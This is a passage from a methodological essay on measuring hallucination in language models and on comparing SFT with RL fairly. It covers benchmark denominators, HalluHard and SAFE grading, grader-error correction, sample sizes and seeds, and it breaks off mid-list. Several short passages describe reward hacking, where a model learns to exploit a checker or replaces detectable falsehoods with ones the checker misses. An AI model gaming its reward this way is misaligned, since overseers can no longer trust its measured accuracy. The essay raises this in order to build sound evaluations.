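Kalai and colleagues treat the error rate as the hallucination rate, so they divide errors by all questions. Becker and colleagues leave refusals out of their biography results, which is equivalent to dividing by attempts. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, divides by questions not answered correctly.

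The choice of denominator matters when training changes what a model gets right. Suppose fine-tuning enables model B to correctly answer 40 of the 60 questions it used to abstain on, and changes nothing else. B now has 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions. It gives the same 20 wrong answers as before, so its hallucination rate is still 20% of all questions. As a share of attempts, however, the rate falls from 50% to 25%, and as a share of questions not answered correctly, it rises from 25% to 50%. A paper that compares SFT with RL should therefore report all three counts, so that readers can calculate any of these rates.

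### The current short-question benchmark

SimpleQA no longer distinguishes between strong models that can search the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% accuracy with search, which is close to the maximum possible score if 3% of the questions are faulty.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, written from academic and industry sources. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, replaced this set with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had previously published, corrected others and added new ones, which left 3,000. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, can also mark an answer as partial.

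The headline figure is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Model A would score 20 and model B zero. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so guessing pays only above 50% confidence. The company reports the hallucination rate separately:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

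On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score is 22 points lower than its accuracy, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also between four and five times as many wrong ones.

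Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of questions correctly. Its rate is low partly because it leaves many questions unanswered, which may not suit every user.

These rates are easy to misread. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original question set, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It would be natural to conclude that 86% of its answers were false. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that it did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. (Scores on the original set are not comparable with those on version 1.1.)

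### Long answers, one claim at a time

A single score for a whole biography or medical explanation loses most of the information, because the text can be right in most places and wrong in a few. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into atomic claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815" contains two such claims, one about where she was born and one about when. Becker and colleagues' biography test followed this pattern.

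Wikipedia does not cover everything, so a later method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), searches the web. It came with LongFact, a benchmark of long answers. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. VeriScore, a later variant, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it skips opinions and advice.

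Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE's search tool returns only short snippets of each page, which may omit the table or footnote containing the evidence for a technical claim. SAFE may then mark a true claim as unsupported. It can also accept a false claim if a vaguely worded snippet appears to confirm it.

Their own benchmark, HalluHard, deals with this by opening the documents. It has 950 starting questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns, and the prompts tell the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, the grading then works as follows:

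1. An extractor picks out checkable claims, each with the source the model cited for it.
2. A planner searches for evidence, for at most five rounds, and fetches full texts, including PDFs.
3. A retrieval step keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judging model decides whether the cited source is correct and whether it supports the claim. If it cannot decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

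A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a tested model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but the benchmark requires answers that do not change over time. A true statement with the wrong source also counts, so HalluHard's rates are probably higher than the share of statements that are false.

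For programming, the grader reads the whole response and flags it if it installs a package, imports a module or calls a function that doesn't exist. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for some of the models Fan and colleagues tested, all of which now have successors.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
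| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The average combines per-claim rates from three columns with a per-response rate from the programming column. Without programming, the gap between the top two rows grows from 8 points to about 15.

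Most of the failures are unsupported content rather than invented sources. On research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still did not match the cited source. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking had a similar rate of bad references (6.4%), but 51.6% of its claims did not match the source. A grader that only checked whether the cited paper existed would have missed nearly all of these content errors.

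Mistakes also carry over from one turn to the next, which a single-question test cannot detect. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, and the hallucination rate tended to rise with each turn on the tasks that required citations.

### Longer answers contain more falsehoods at the same rate

An answer with 10 claims, 2 of them false, and an answer with 25 claims, 5 of them false, both have a hallucination rate of 20% per claim. The longer answer contains 3 more false claims but also 12 more true ones. The rate alone doesn't show this difference, and it isn't obvious which answer is better.

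When Fan and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on HalluHard's legal questions, its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of claims available for checking rose from 1,184 to 1,454, even though the researchers took no more than five from each response. Multiplying the rate by the number of claims gives about 547 hallucinated claims in the sample at low effort and 651 at high effort.

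Fan and colleagues say that drawing a fixed number of claims at random from each response keeps models comparable. Otherwise, they argue, a model could inflate its accuracy by making fewer and less informative claims. Sampling stops a few very long answers from dominating the result, but it doesn't solve the problem of length, because five random claims from either answer in the example would contain one false claim on average.

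LongFact tries to give credit for the amount of information by combining two numbers. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$, up to a maximum of 1. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Both answers have a precision of 0.8. With a target of 20 claims, the short answer has a recall of 0.4 and scores 0.53, while the long one has a recall of 1 and scores 0.89. The long answer scores higher despite containing more false claims because it also contains more true ones.

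If a hallucination rate is measured as the share of responses with at least one false claim, a training method that makes answers longer will look worse even if its claims are just as reliable. When each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 25 claims has a 40% chance. Studies should therefore report average answer length and the number of false claims per answer alongside any rate.

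### Answers checked against a supplied source

In this kind of test, the model summarizes a document or answers questions about it. The grader receives the same document and marks any claim that the document doesn't support. The grader doesn't need to search the web, because a claim only has to match the document, not the real world. If the document says the Olympics took place on Mars, the grader accepts a summary that repeats this. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers do this grading by hand for InstructGPT.

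Specialised models now do much of the measuring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures factuality partly with a leaderboard based on the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, a classifier from the company Vectara that scores how well a summary agrees with its source.

Artificial Analysis applies a much harsher rule in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The tested model drafts legal documents for 120 private tasks, and a panel of three judges grades each draft against a list of criteria. Each draft is also checked against the source documents. A single material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero. The denominator is the number of tasks, so longer documents have more chances to fail.

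Fan and colleagues object to using tests with supplied sources to measure hallucination in general, because the result depends heavily on whether the model follows the instruction to use only the document. This matters when comparing training methods because either SFT or RL may make a model better at following instructions, which could lower its hallucination rate on this kind of test without changing how often it makes up facts such as birthdays.

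### Questions that have no answer

Researchers can also ask a model about things that do not exist, such as a painting they made up. The model should abstain or say that the thing does not exist, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions for which it supplies details instead. Grading is simple because any specific answer is wrong. But a model that refuses every question scores perfectly, so the test also needs questions about real things.

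Fan and colleagues ran a small experiment with 350 short questions. For art and research papers, they used the same question templates for fictitious items and for obscure but real ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain on the fictitious items and had more trouble with the real ones.

They hypothesize that the training data contains nothing about an invented title but a little about an obscure real one. The model therefore has some chance of guessing right about the real title, and its training has rewarded guessing. Bang and colleagues found something similar with non-existent entities. If the hypothesis is right, a model can do well on invented items and still make up facts about real but obscure ones. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday is of the second kind, because Kalai exists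 and the date is hard to find.

Results on abstention also vary between models. Fan and colleagues cite Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning before answering makes models abstain less. In Fan and colleagues' own test, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. They also cite Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that called for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks that called for a refusal. A training method may therefore improve how well a model answers without improving how well it refuses, or the reverse.

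### What happens when the grader is wrong

Suppose the grader catches a share $s$ of false claims and correctly clears a share $f$ of true ones. If the true hallucination rate is $p$, the rate that the researchers observe is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,s + (1-p)(1-f)$$

The first term is the false claims it catches, and the second is the true claims that it wrongly flags. Now take two arms of an experiment, one trained with SFT and one with RL, which both hallucinate on 20% of claims. The grader catches 90% of false claims in each. It clears 95% of the true claims in one arm, but only 85% in the other:

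$$0.2\cdot 0.9 + 0.8\cdot 0.05 = 22\% \qquad\qquad 0.2\cdot 0.9 + 0.8\cdot 0.15 = 30\%$$

The experiment would report an 8-point difference between the training methods, all of it due to the grader.

This could easily happen. If one method leads the model to write about more obscure or technical details, a grader like SAFE will fail to find evidence for more of its true claims. The arms could also differ in $s$, for instance if one arm's falsehoods are more plausible. That difference is more likely if the same grader supplied the reward during training.

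When $s$ and $f$ are the same in both arms, grading errors cannot create a difference between the arms, but they make a real one look smaller. Subtracting one arm's observed rate from the other's gives the true gap multiplied by $s+f-1$. With $s=90\%$ and $f=85\%$, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.5. The same grader would report a hallucination rate of 15% for a model that never hallucinated. Graders must do much better than that on easy topics, since the GPT-5 models score around 1% on LongFact.

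If researchers know $s$ and $f$, they can undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - (1-f)}{s+f-1}$$

To find these values, people have to check a sample of claims from each arm, which is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label the claims in 10 responses to research questions. There were a little over 120 claims, and labeling them took around 10 hours. The researchers then compared several automatic graders with the labels the students agreed on.

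| Comparison | Is the source correct? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge agreed with people on whether the source supports the claim more often than the other graders did, but less often than the two students agreed with each other. In this small sample, the judge's lead of three percentage points over the OpenAI model is about four claims, so it could be due to chance.

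Agreement also combines missed falsehoods and false alarms into one number, so it doesn't show whether the measured rate is too high or too low. HalluHard's judge disagreed with people on 12.1% of content verdicts. If these disagreements were all false alarms, the measured rate would be about 12 points too high, and if they were all missed falsehoods, about 12 points too low. Equal numbers of each would leave the rate correct. Grader errors alone could therefore make two arms with identical agreement differ by as much as 24 points. A paper that reports agreement should report $s$ and $f$ separately for each arm.

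Many benchmarks publish less than this. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience. It said it chose the new grader for its "strong agreement with human judgment" but gave no figure for that agreement. The same update changed the graders of two other tests and revised a fourth. Artificial Analysis reported that the update moved most models by less than a point on its overall index. One model gained 2.7 points, although the model itself had not changed.

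### Benchmarks that are now weak evidence

Papers on training methods still often report results on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, probably because both are free, quick to run and familiar to reviewers. Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA around questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model fails by repeating a popular misconception that it learned from human text. Comparisons of SFT and RL concern a different kind of falsehood, in which the model invents a fact it never learned, such as someone's birthday. In the common multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model doesn't write anything and normally has no option to abstain. The questions and answers have been online since 2021, so they may well be in the pretraining data of newer models.

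HaluEval, a benchmark from 2023, mostly tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations in ready-made answers. ChatGPT wrote most of the hallucinated answers. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues treats this kind of classification as no harder than generating valid text. A model can therefore get better at spotting ChatGPT's older mistakes while still making its own. A good HaluEval score may indicate that a model can grade answers, but it is poor evidence of how often the model hallucinates.

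Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions in its newer benchmark private so that they don't leak into training data. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. Models had had little time to learn the public questions by then, so this mainly confirms that the two sets are equally hard. If models later do better on the public set, that will be a sign that its questions have leaked into training data.

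Outsiders cannot check private benchmarks, and developers sometimes disclose very little about them. OpenAI reported results on an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the method in the model's system card. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot tell how precise the measured rate is. A rate of 20% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points with 100 independent items, but about ±1.4 points with 3,000.

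A model's reasoning effort setting can affect its hallucination rate even more. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated at a rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at high effort, although its weights, and therefore its training, were the same. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note on OpenAI's announcement that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". A comparison of SFT with RL has to hold reasoning effort fixed, or it may measure the effect of how long the models were allowed to think.

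## What makes a comparison between training methods reliable?

Fixing the reasoning effort removes one difference between two models that is unrelated to their training. A reliable comparison removes as many of these differences as possible, so that the training method is the best remaining explanation for a gap in hallucination rates. Few experiments come close to this standard, and Jiang and colleagues write in their survey that a systematic comparison of the SFT and RL stages is missing.

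### Released models, successive checkpoints and branches

The weakest design compares finished models from different developers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models on mathematics under standardized conditions and concluded that SFT generalizes better than RL. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, OpenThinker scored 30.5% after SFT and Open Reasoner Zero scored 19.7% after RL. Both descend from Qwen2.5 7B, but OpenThinker started from the instruction-tuned version and Open Reasoner Zero started from the base model. OpenThinker also learned from reasoning written by the much larger, RL-trained DeepSeek-R1. The 11-point gap could come from the training methods, the different starting points or R1's worked solutions, and even careful retesting cannot separate these causes.

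Comparing successive checkpoints of one model, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT, holds the pretraining fixed. But an RL stage usually adds new prompts, new judgments and extra training time as well as a new method, so the comparison measures only their combined effect.

The result also depends on when the developer stopped SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on examples of reasoning and then used RL on maths problems. The model's TruthfulQA score was 67.0 before SFT, 59.5 after SFT and 65.2 after RL. RL raised the score by 5.7 points, but the final score was still 1.8 points lower than before SFT. TruthfulQA is weak evidence about hallucination, but the choice of baseline can create the same ambiguity with any benchmark.

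In the strongest design, researchers copy one checkpoint, train each copy with a different method, keep everything else the same, and repeat the training with new random seeds. Because the copies have the same history, the method is the likely cause if results differ more between methods than between repeated runs of the same method.

Even then, the conclusion covers only the model, data and reward tested. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) list surprising claims about RL, such as that a single training example can work as well as a whole dataset. They attribute the field's conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task. A branched experiment should therefore use at least two base models.

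### Where the branches should start

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) explains why a released chat model is a poor starting point for comparing training methods. Developers have usually already tuned such a model with RL to balance many abilities, so an improvement on one narrow test may hide losses elsewhere. The paper's experiments start from models that have had only SFT, such as the 8B model from Tulu 3's SFT stage.

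The length of the SFT run also matters. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B Vision on a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. They started separate RL runs from many points along the SFT run. They then tested the models with a changed rule, under which the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early, at checkpoint 140, and then declined while accuracy under the original rule kept rising.

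RL recovered part of this loss, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the ordinary problems. Earlier checkpoints failed too often and later ones succeeded too often, so the rewards varied too little for the model to learn much. A researcher who tested only one checkpoint could conclude that RL doesn't help (at checkpoint 300) or that it does (at checkpoint 800). *PriFT* (2026) describes a related pattern in which a model trained with ordinary SFT was weaker than one trained with a modified form of SFT, but improved more with RL.

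We would learn little about RL as developers use it by comparing pure SFT with pure RL from the same pretrained model, because RL without SFT can fail to train the model properly or can damage it. When Jin and colleagues tried RL without SFT, training could "hardly converge". The base model followed the task instructions so poorly that nearly all its answers got low scores, which made the updates unstable. They also show a run in which the reward rose while the success rate stayed low, because the model had learned to exploit the scoring. In another trial, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B with 400 steps of GRPO and no SFT. Its score on one maths competition rose from 7.7 to 12.3, but its score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5.

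Pure RL works for some models. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Open Reasoner Zero scored 83.9% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, against 64.6% for its base model. But the 1.5B version of the same base model solved 3.3% of these problems before RL and 12.0% after, while Qwen's instruction-tuned version solved 57.5%. RL seems to work only if the model already gets a fair number of answers right in the required format and, for hallucination, already abstains sometimes. Most experiments can therefore only compare adding RL after SFT with adding more SFT, and researchers should describe the results that way.

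### What each arm can learn from

Both training methods should use the same prompts, since otherwise one might train the model more on the topics in the test. Giving both methods the same information is harder.

Suppose experts have answered 10,000 questions, and the RL reward comes from a checker that searches the web. If the model samples eight answers to each question, RL trains it on the checker's verdicts on 80,000 of its own answers, including verdicts on facts the experts never mentioned. SFT uses only the 10,000 expert answers. A fairer comparison would use SFT on examples selected with the same checker, much like the knowledge-limited SFT of Becker and colleagues.

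Alternatively, researchers can restrict the reward to information that the SFT arm also has. *RLSR* (2025) comes close to this by training both arms on the same datasets and using text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to derive the reward from the supervised data. On one dataset, RL with the weaker embedding model tied with SFT for Qwen-32B, winning on 9 of 18 benchmarks. With a stronger embedding model, it won on 12. The stronger model added knowledge of language, so the two arms still did not have exactly the same information.

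RL can also change a model when the reward contains no information. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average, it favored whichever action the starting model preferred. If a model prefers guessing to abstaining, GRPO might increase guessing even if the reward is unrelated to truth.

A short RL run with random rewards can check whether an improvement depends on the content of the reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran this control in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained models to reason in Greek. RL with real rewards reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it about the same, so the content of the reward clearly mattered in this case.

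### Three meanings of equal training

Researchers who say they trained both arms equally may mean any of three things, and these can favor different methods. As a rough count, let one unit be the compute needed to run an answer through the model once. Computing the weight update takes about two more units, so SFT uses about 3 units per answer. GRPO uses about 5 because it also generates the answer and runs it through the reference model. With eight answers per prompt, GRPO uses about 40 units per prompt, or about 13 times as much as SFT with one answer, not counting the compute for the reward.

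| What is equal | SFT arm | RL arm | What the result answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | one pass over 10,000 expert answers | one pass over the same 10,000 prompts | Which method learns more from a fixed set of prompts? |
| Computing time | about 13 passes, or 130,000 examples | one pass over 10,000 prompts | Which method should a developer with a fixed computing budget choose? |
| Tuning effort | its best settings after, say, six trials | its best settings after six trials | How well does each method do when someone has tuned it properly? |

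If RL and SFT train on the same number of examples, RL gets far more computing time. If they get equal computing time, SFT might repeat its examples so often that further training makes the model worse, so researchers should let it stop early. Giving both methods equal tuning effort avoids judging either by a badly chosen learning rate, but it doesn't account for the computing time each trial takes. Researchers should report which standard they used and, ideally, results under a second one.

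Each training method should be tuned separately, because SFT and RL compute their updates differently and a learning rate that suits one may hold back the other. *SuperRL* (2025) instead gives all the methods it compares the same learning rate, weight decay and schedule, and describes this as a way to ensure a fair comparison. Its SFT baseline was also the checkpoint with the highest test score during 25 passes over the data, which makes SFT look better than it would on new questions. Researchers should choose settings and checkpoints using a separate set of validation prompts.

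A weak baseline can also make training appear to help when it doesn't. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning and found that most underreported how well the models did before RL. In several cases, the model after RL did worse than the properly tested starting model. In the LessWrong version of their analysis, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, they say that better prompts, recommended sampling temperatures and better parsing of answers could have produced the claimed gains without training.

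A hallucination test could go wrong in the same way. If the starting model writes "I'm not certain who that is" and the grader recognizes only "I don't know" as an abstention, the grader will count a harmless answer as wrong. RL could then appear to reduce hallucination when it has only taught the model the expected phrase.

### What to report besides the hallucination rate

Researchers have to report answer length alongside the hallucination rate because RL on preferences often changes length. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls length the most-rewarded surface feature and the easiest to over-optimize. Researchers can also ask every model for answers of about the same length, but then they are testing how well the models do under that instruction.

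A reliable comparison also has to account for how often each model abstains. If the SFT model abstains on 10% of questions and the RL model on 30%, the RL model may give fewer wrong answers only because it answers fewer questions. To check, researchers can discard the SFT model's least confident answers until it also leaves 30% of questions unanswered, then compare the remaining errors. If the gap disappears, RL has made the model more cautious but no better at recognizing which questions it can answer correctly.

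Researchers should also test the general ability of the models in each arm, since a lower hallucination rate may not make up for losing the ability to follow instructions or write code. The fall in safety score in Jin and colleagues' trial would not have appeared in a report that covered only mathematics.

The models being compared should all be tested on the same hardware and software. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested identical models on five computing clusters and saw accuracy on AIME 2024 vary by up to 8 percentage points for a 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B model. Many papers claim improvements of that size, which is only about two questions on the 30-question test.

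### Why the grader must differ from the reward

Suppose 20% of a model's claims are false, and the checker that supplies its reward detects only half of these. During RL, the model replaces every detectable falsehood with an undetectable one. If researchers use the same checker to grade the result, the measured rate falls from 10% to 0%, although the true rate is still 20%. SFT on expert answers doesn't train the model toward errors the checker misses, so the comparison would favor RL even if RL hadn't reduced hallucination.

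Lambert describes two experiments that measured this problem for preference rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As RL continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, used only one for RL, and scored the result with both. This second method takes few resources, but its two reward models learn from the same kind of data and may make the same mistakes.

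In a hallucination study, the reward model and the grader can miss the same falsehoods if they rely on the same search results or were trained on the same labels, even if they are different models. The grader should use different evidence, such as reference answers that were not used in training. People who don't know which training method produced each answer should also check a sample of the grader's judgments.

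### The fall from 85.5% to 37.7%

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) used DPO to train a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 21,000 pairs of answers from HaluEval. In each pair, the preferred answer was faithful to the source and the rejected one contained a hallucination. On 4,500 held-out prompts, the measured hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%.

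The grader was a detector based on DeBERTa, a small text classifier. Chundru and Biswas had trained it on HaluEval to distinguish the benchmark's faithful answers from its hallucinated ones. The detector was not used directly in the DPO training, but the labels for the training pairs also came from HaluEval, so DPO trained the small model to favor the kind of answer the detector had been trained to accept. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge this and call the result "a co-evaluation rather than a fully held-out test".

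Their other experiments suggest how the detector could be wrong. When they hid the source documents, its F1 score on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so it could detect most of HaluEval's hallucinated answers without them. A model could pass such a detector by imitating the style of the faithful answers. The detector also did little better than chance on biomedical claims, because it labeled nearly all of them as hallucinated. It may also have mislabeled many of the original model's answers as hallucinated, since they were not in its training data.

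By the grader-error formula, the true hallucination rate could have been 35% both before and after DPO. The detector would have to catch 95% of hallucinations both times, but wrongly flag 80% of faithful answers before DPO and 7% after. This is an extreme case, and some of the improvement is probably real. But no person checked the two models' answers, so we can't tell from the published figures how much.

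The experiment used enough prompts, since 4,500 of them give a margin of error of only about 2 points on the difference. But it has no SFT arm, and SFT on the 21,000 faithful answers might have produced much of the same fall. The experiment is therefore evidence that DPO can change a detector's score, but it doesn't show whether preference training or RL works better than SFT.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

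Suppose one arm really hallucinates on 20% of prompts and the other on 15%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each arm answers a separate set of prompts, the number needed per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2} = \frac{7.84\,(0.16+0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

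$p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two hallucination rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Researchers need roughly four times as many prompts to detect a difference half as large.

Many studies use far fewer. With 30 prompts per arm and rates near 20%, the 95% confidence interval on the difference extends

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 0.2\cdot 0.8}{30}} \approx \pm 20 \text{ points}$$

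around the observed value. An experiment of this size would detect the 5-point difference only about 8% of the time. When it did, the observed gap would have to be about 19 points or more, so a small study that finds a significant difference will probably exaggerate it.

Researchers can do better by giving both arms the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error. It works because some questions are hard for every model. Suppose both arms hallucinate on 10% of prompts, only the SFT arm on another 10%, and only the RL arm on 5%. The rates are still 20% and 15%, but the variance of the difference on each prompt is now

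$$0.10 + 0.05 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475$$

instead of 0.2875. About 460 prompts are then enough, instead of 900 for each arm.

In tests that count individual claims, claims from the same answer are not independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes will be wrong. A test with 500 biographies of 20 claims each may therefore be closer to 500 observations than to 10,000. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

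The same model can also answer the same question differently each time. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports 30 runs of several models and reasoning strategies, and the results overlap so much that comparing single runs can reverse their ranking. Sampling several answers to each question makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behavior being measured and can increase the error.

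### How many training runs?

So far, each arm has been a single model. But a claim about a training method is a claim about all the models it might produce, and training the same model again with a new seed can give a different result. If each arm has $S$ seeds and the results of an arm have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the 95% interval on the difference is

$$\pm\; t_{2S-2}\;\sigma\sqrt{2/S}$$

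The formula uses $t$ instead of 1.96 because $\sigma$ is estimated from only a few runs. With three seeds per arm, $t$ is 2.78. The number of prompts isn't in the formula because, however precisely a model is measured, it is still only one sample of what the training method can produce.

| Seeds per arm | Spread of 1 point | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.3 | ±6.8 | ±10.0 |
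| 5 | ±1.5 | ±4.4 | ±6.4 |
| 8 | ±1.1 | ±3.2 | ±4.7 |

With three seeds and a spread of 3 points, an experiment can therefore miss a 5-point difference however many prompts it uses.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with three seeds, changing only the order of the data and the starting values of the added LoRA matrices. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. For weeks they had been interpreting differences between datasets and recipes that were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores. They calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 seeds per arm to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

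In the low-scoring run, the model more often answered "unknown" to logic statements that were true. A change like that could greatly affect the results of a hallucination test, where "unknown" counts as an abstention. If the tendency to abstain varies between seeds, the hallucination rate will too.

Other experiments found less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL runs on programming with three seeds, and the standard deviation of the success rate was below 0.5 points for a 32B model and up to 1 point for a 7B model. But one group of the 32B runs had a spread of 1.3 points in how often programs exceeded their time or memory limits. Researchers therefore cannot infer how much hallucination varies between seeds from the variation in another measure, even in the same runs.

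*SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds for two RL methods and one SFT method, and found SFT slightly more stable. Comparing RL and SFT with one run each is therefore risky, and the RL result is probably slightly less reliable. Even with ten seeds, 95% confidence intervals calculated with the usual multiplier of 1.96 can be misleading, as *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) warns. This can happen when a method usually works but occasionally collapses, so papers should report the result of every run as well as the average.

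### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose an SFT model and an RL model each hallucinate on 6 of 30 prompts. The observed difference is zero, but its confidence interval runs from −20 to +20 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out that RL eliminated hallucination or doubled it. Papers often mistakenly treat a non-significant result like this as evidence that the methods are equivalent.

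To show that two methods are practically the same, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the limit is 3 points, they need almost 1,400 unpaired prompts per arm even when the observed difference is zero, and they also need enough seeds.

### A sound three-arm experiment

The following experiment would answer whether RL reduces hallucination more than further SFT does. The exact numbers are one reasonable choice among several.

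1. **Start.** Use an open 8B model that has had SFT but no RL and already abstains on some questions. Repeat the experiment from an earlier SFT checkpoint and with a second base model.
2. **Training material.** Collect 10,000 factual questions with expert answers, and build a checker that compares the model's answers with retrieved documents. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.
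3. **Ordinary SFT arm.** Continue SFT on the expert answers.
4. **Checked SFT arm.** Let the starting model write eight answers to each question, score them with the checker, and train on the best one. If all eight are wrong, train on "I don't know".
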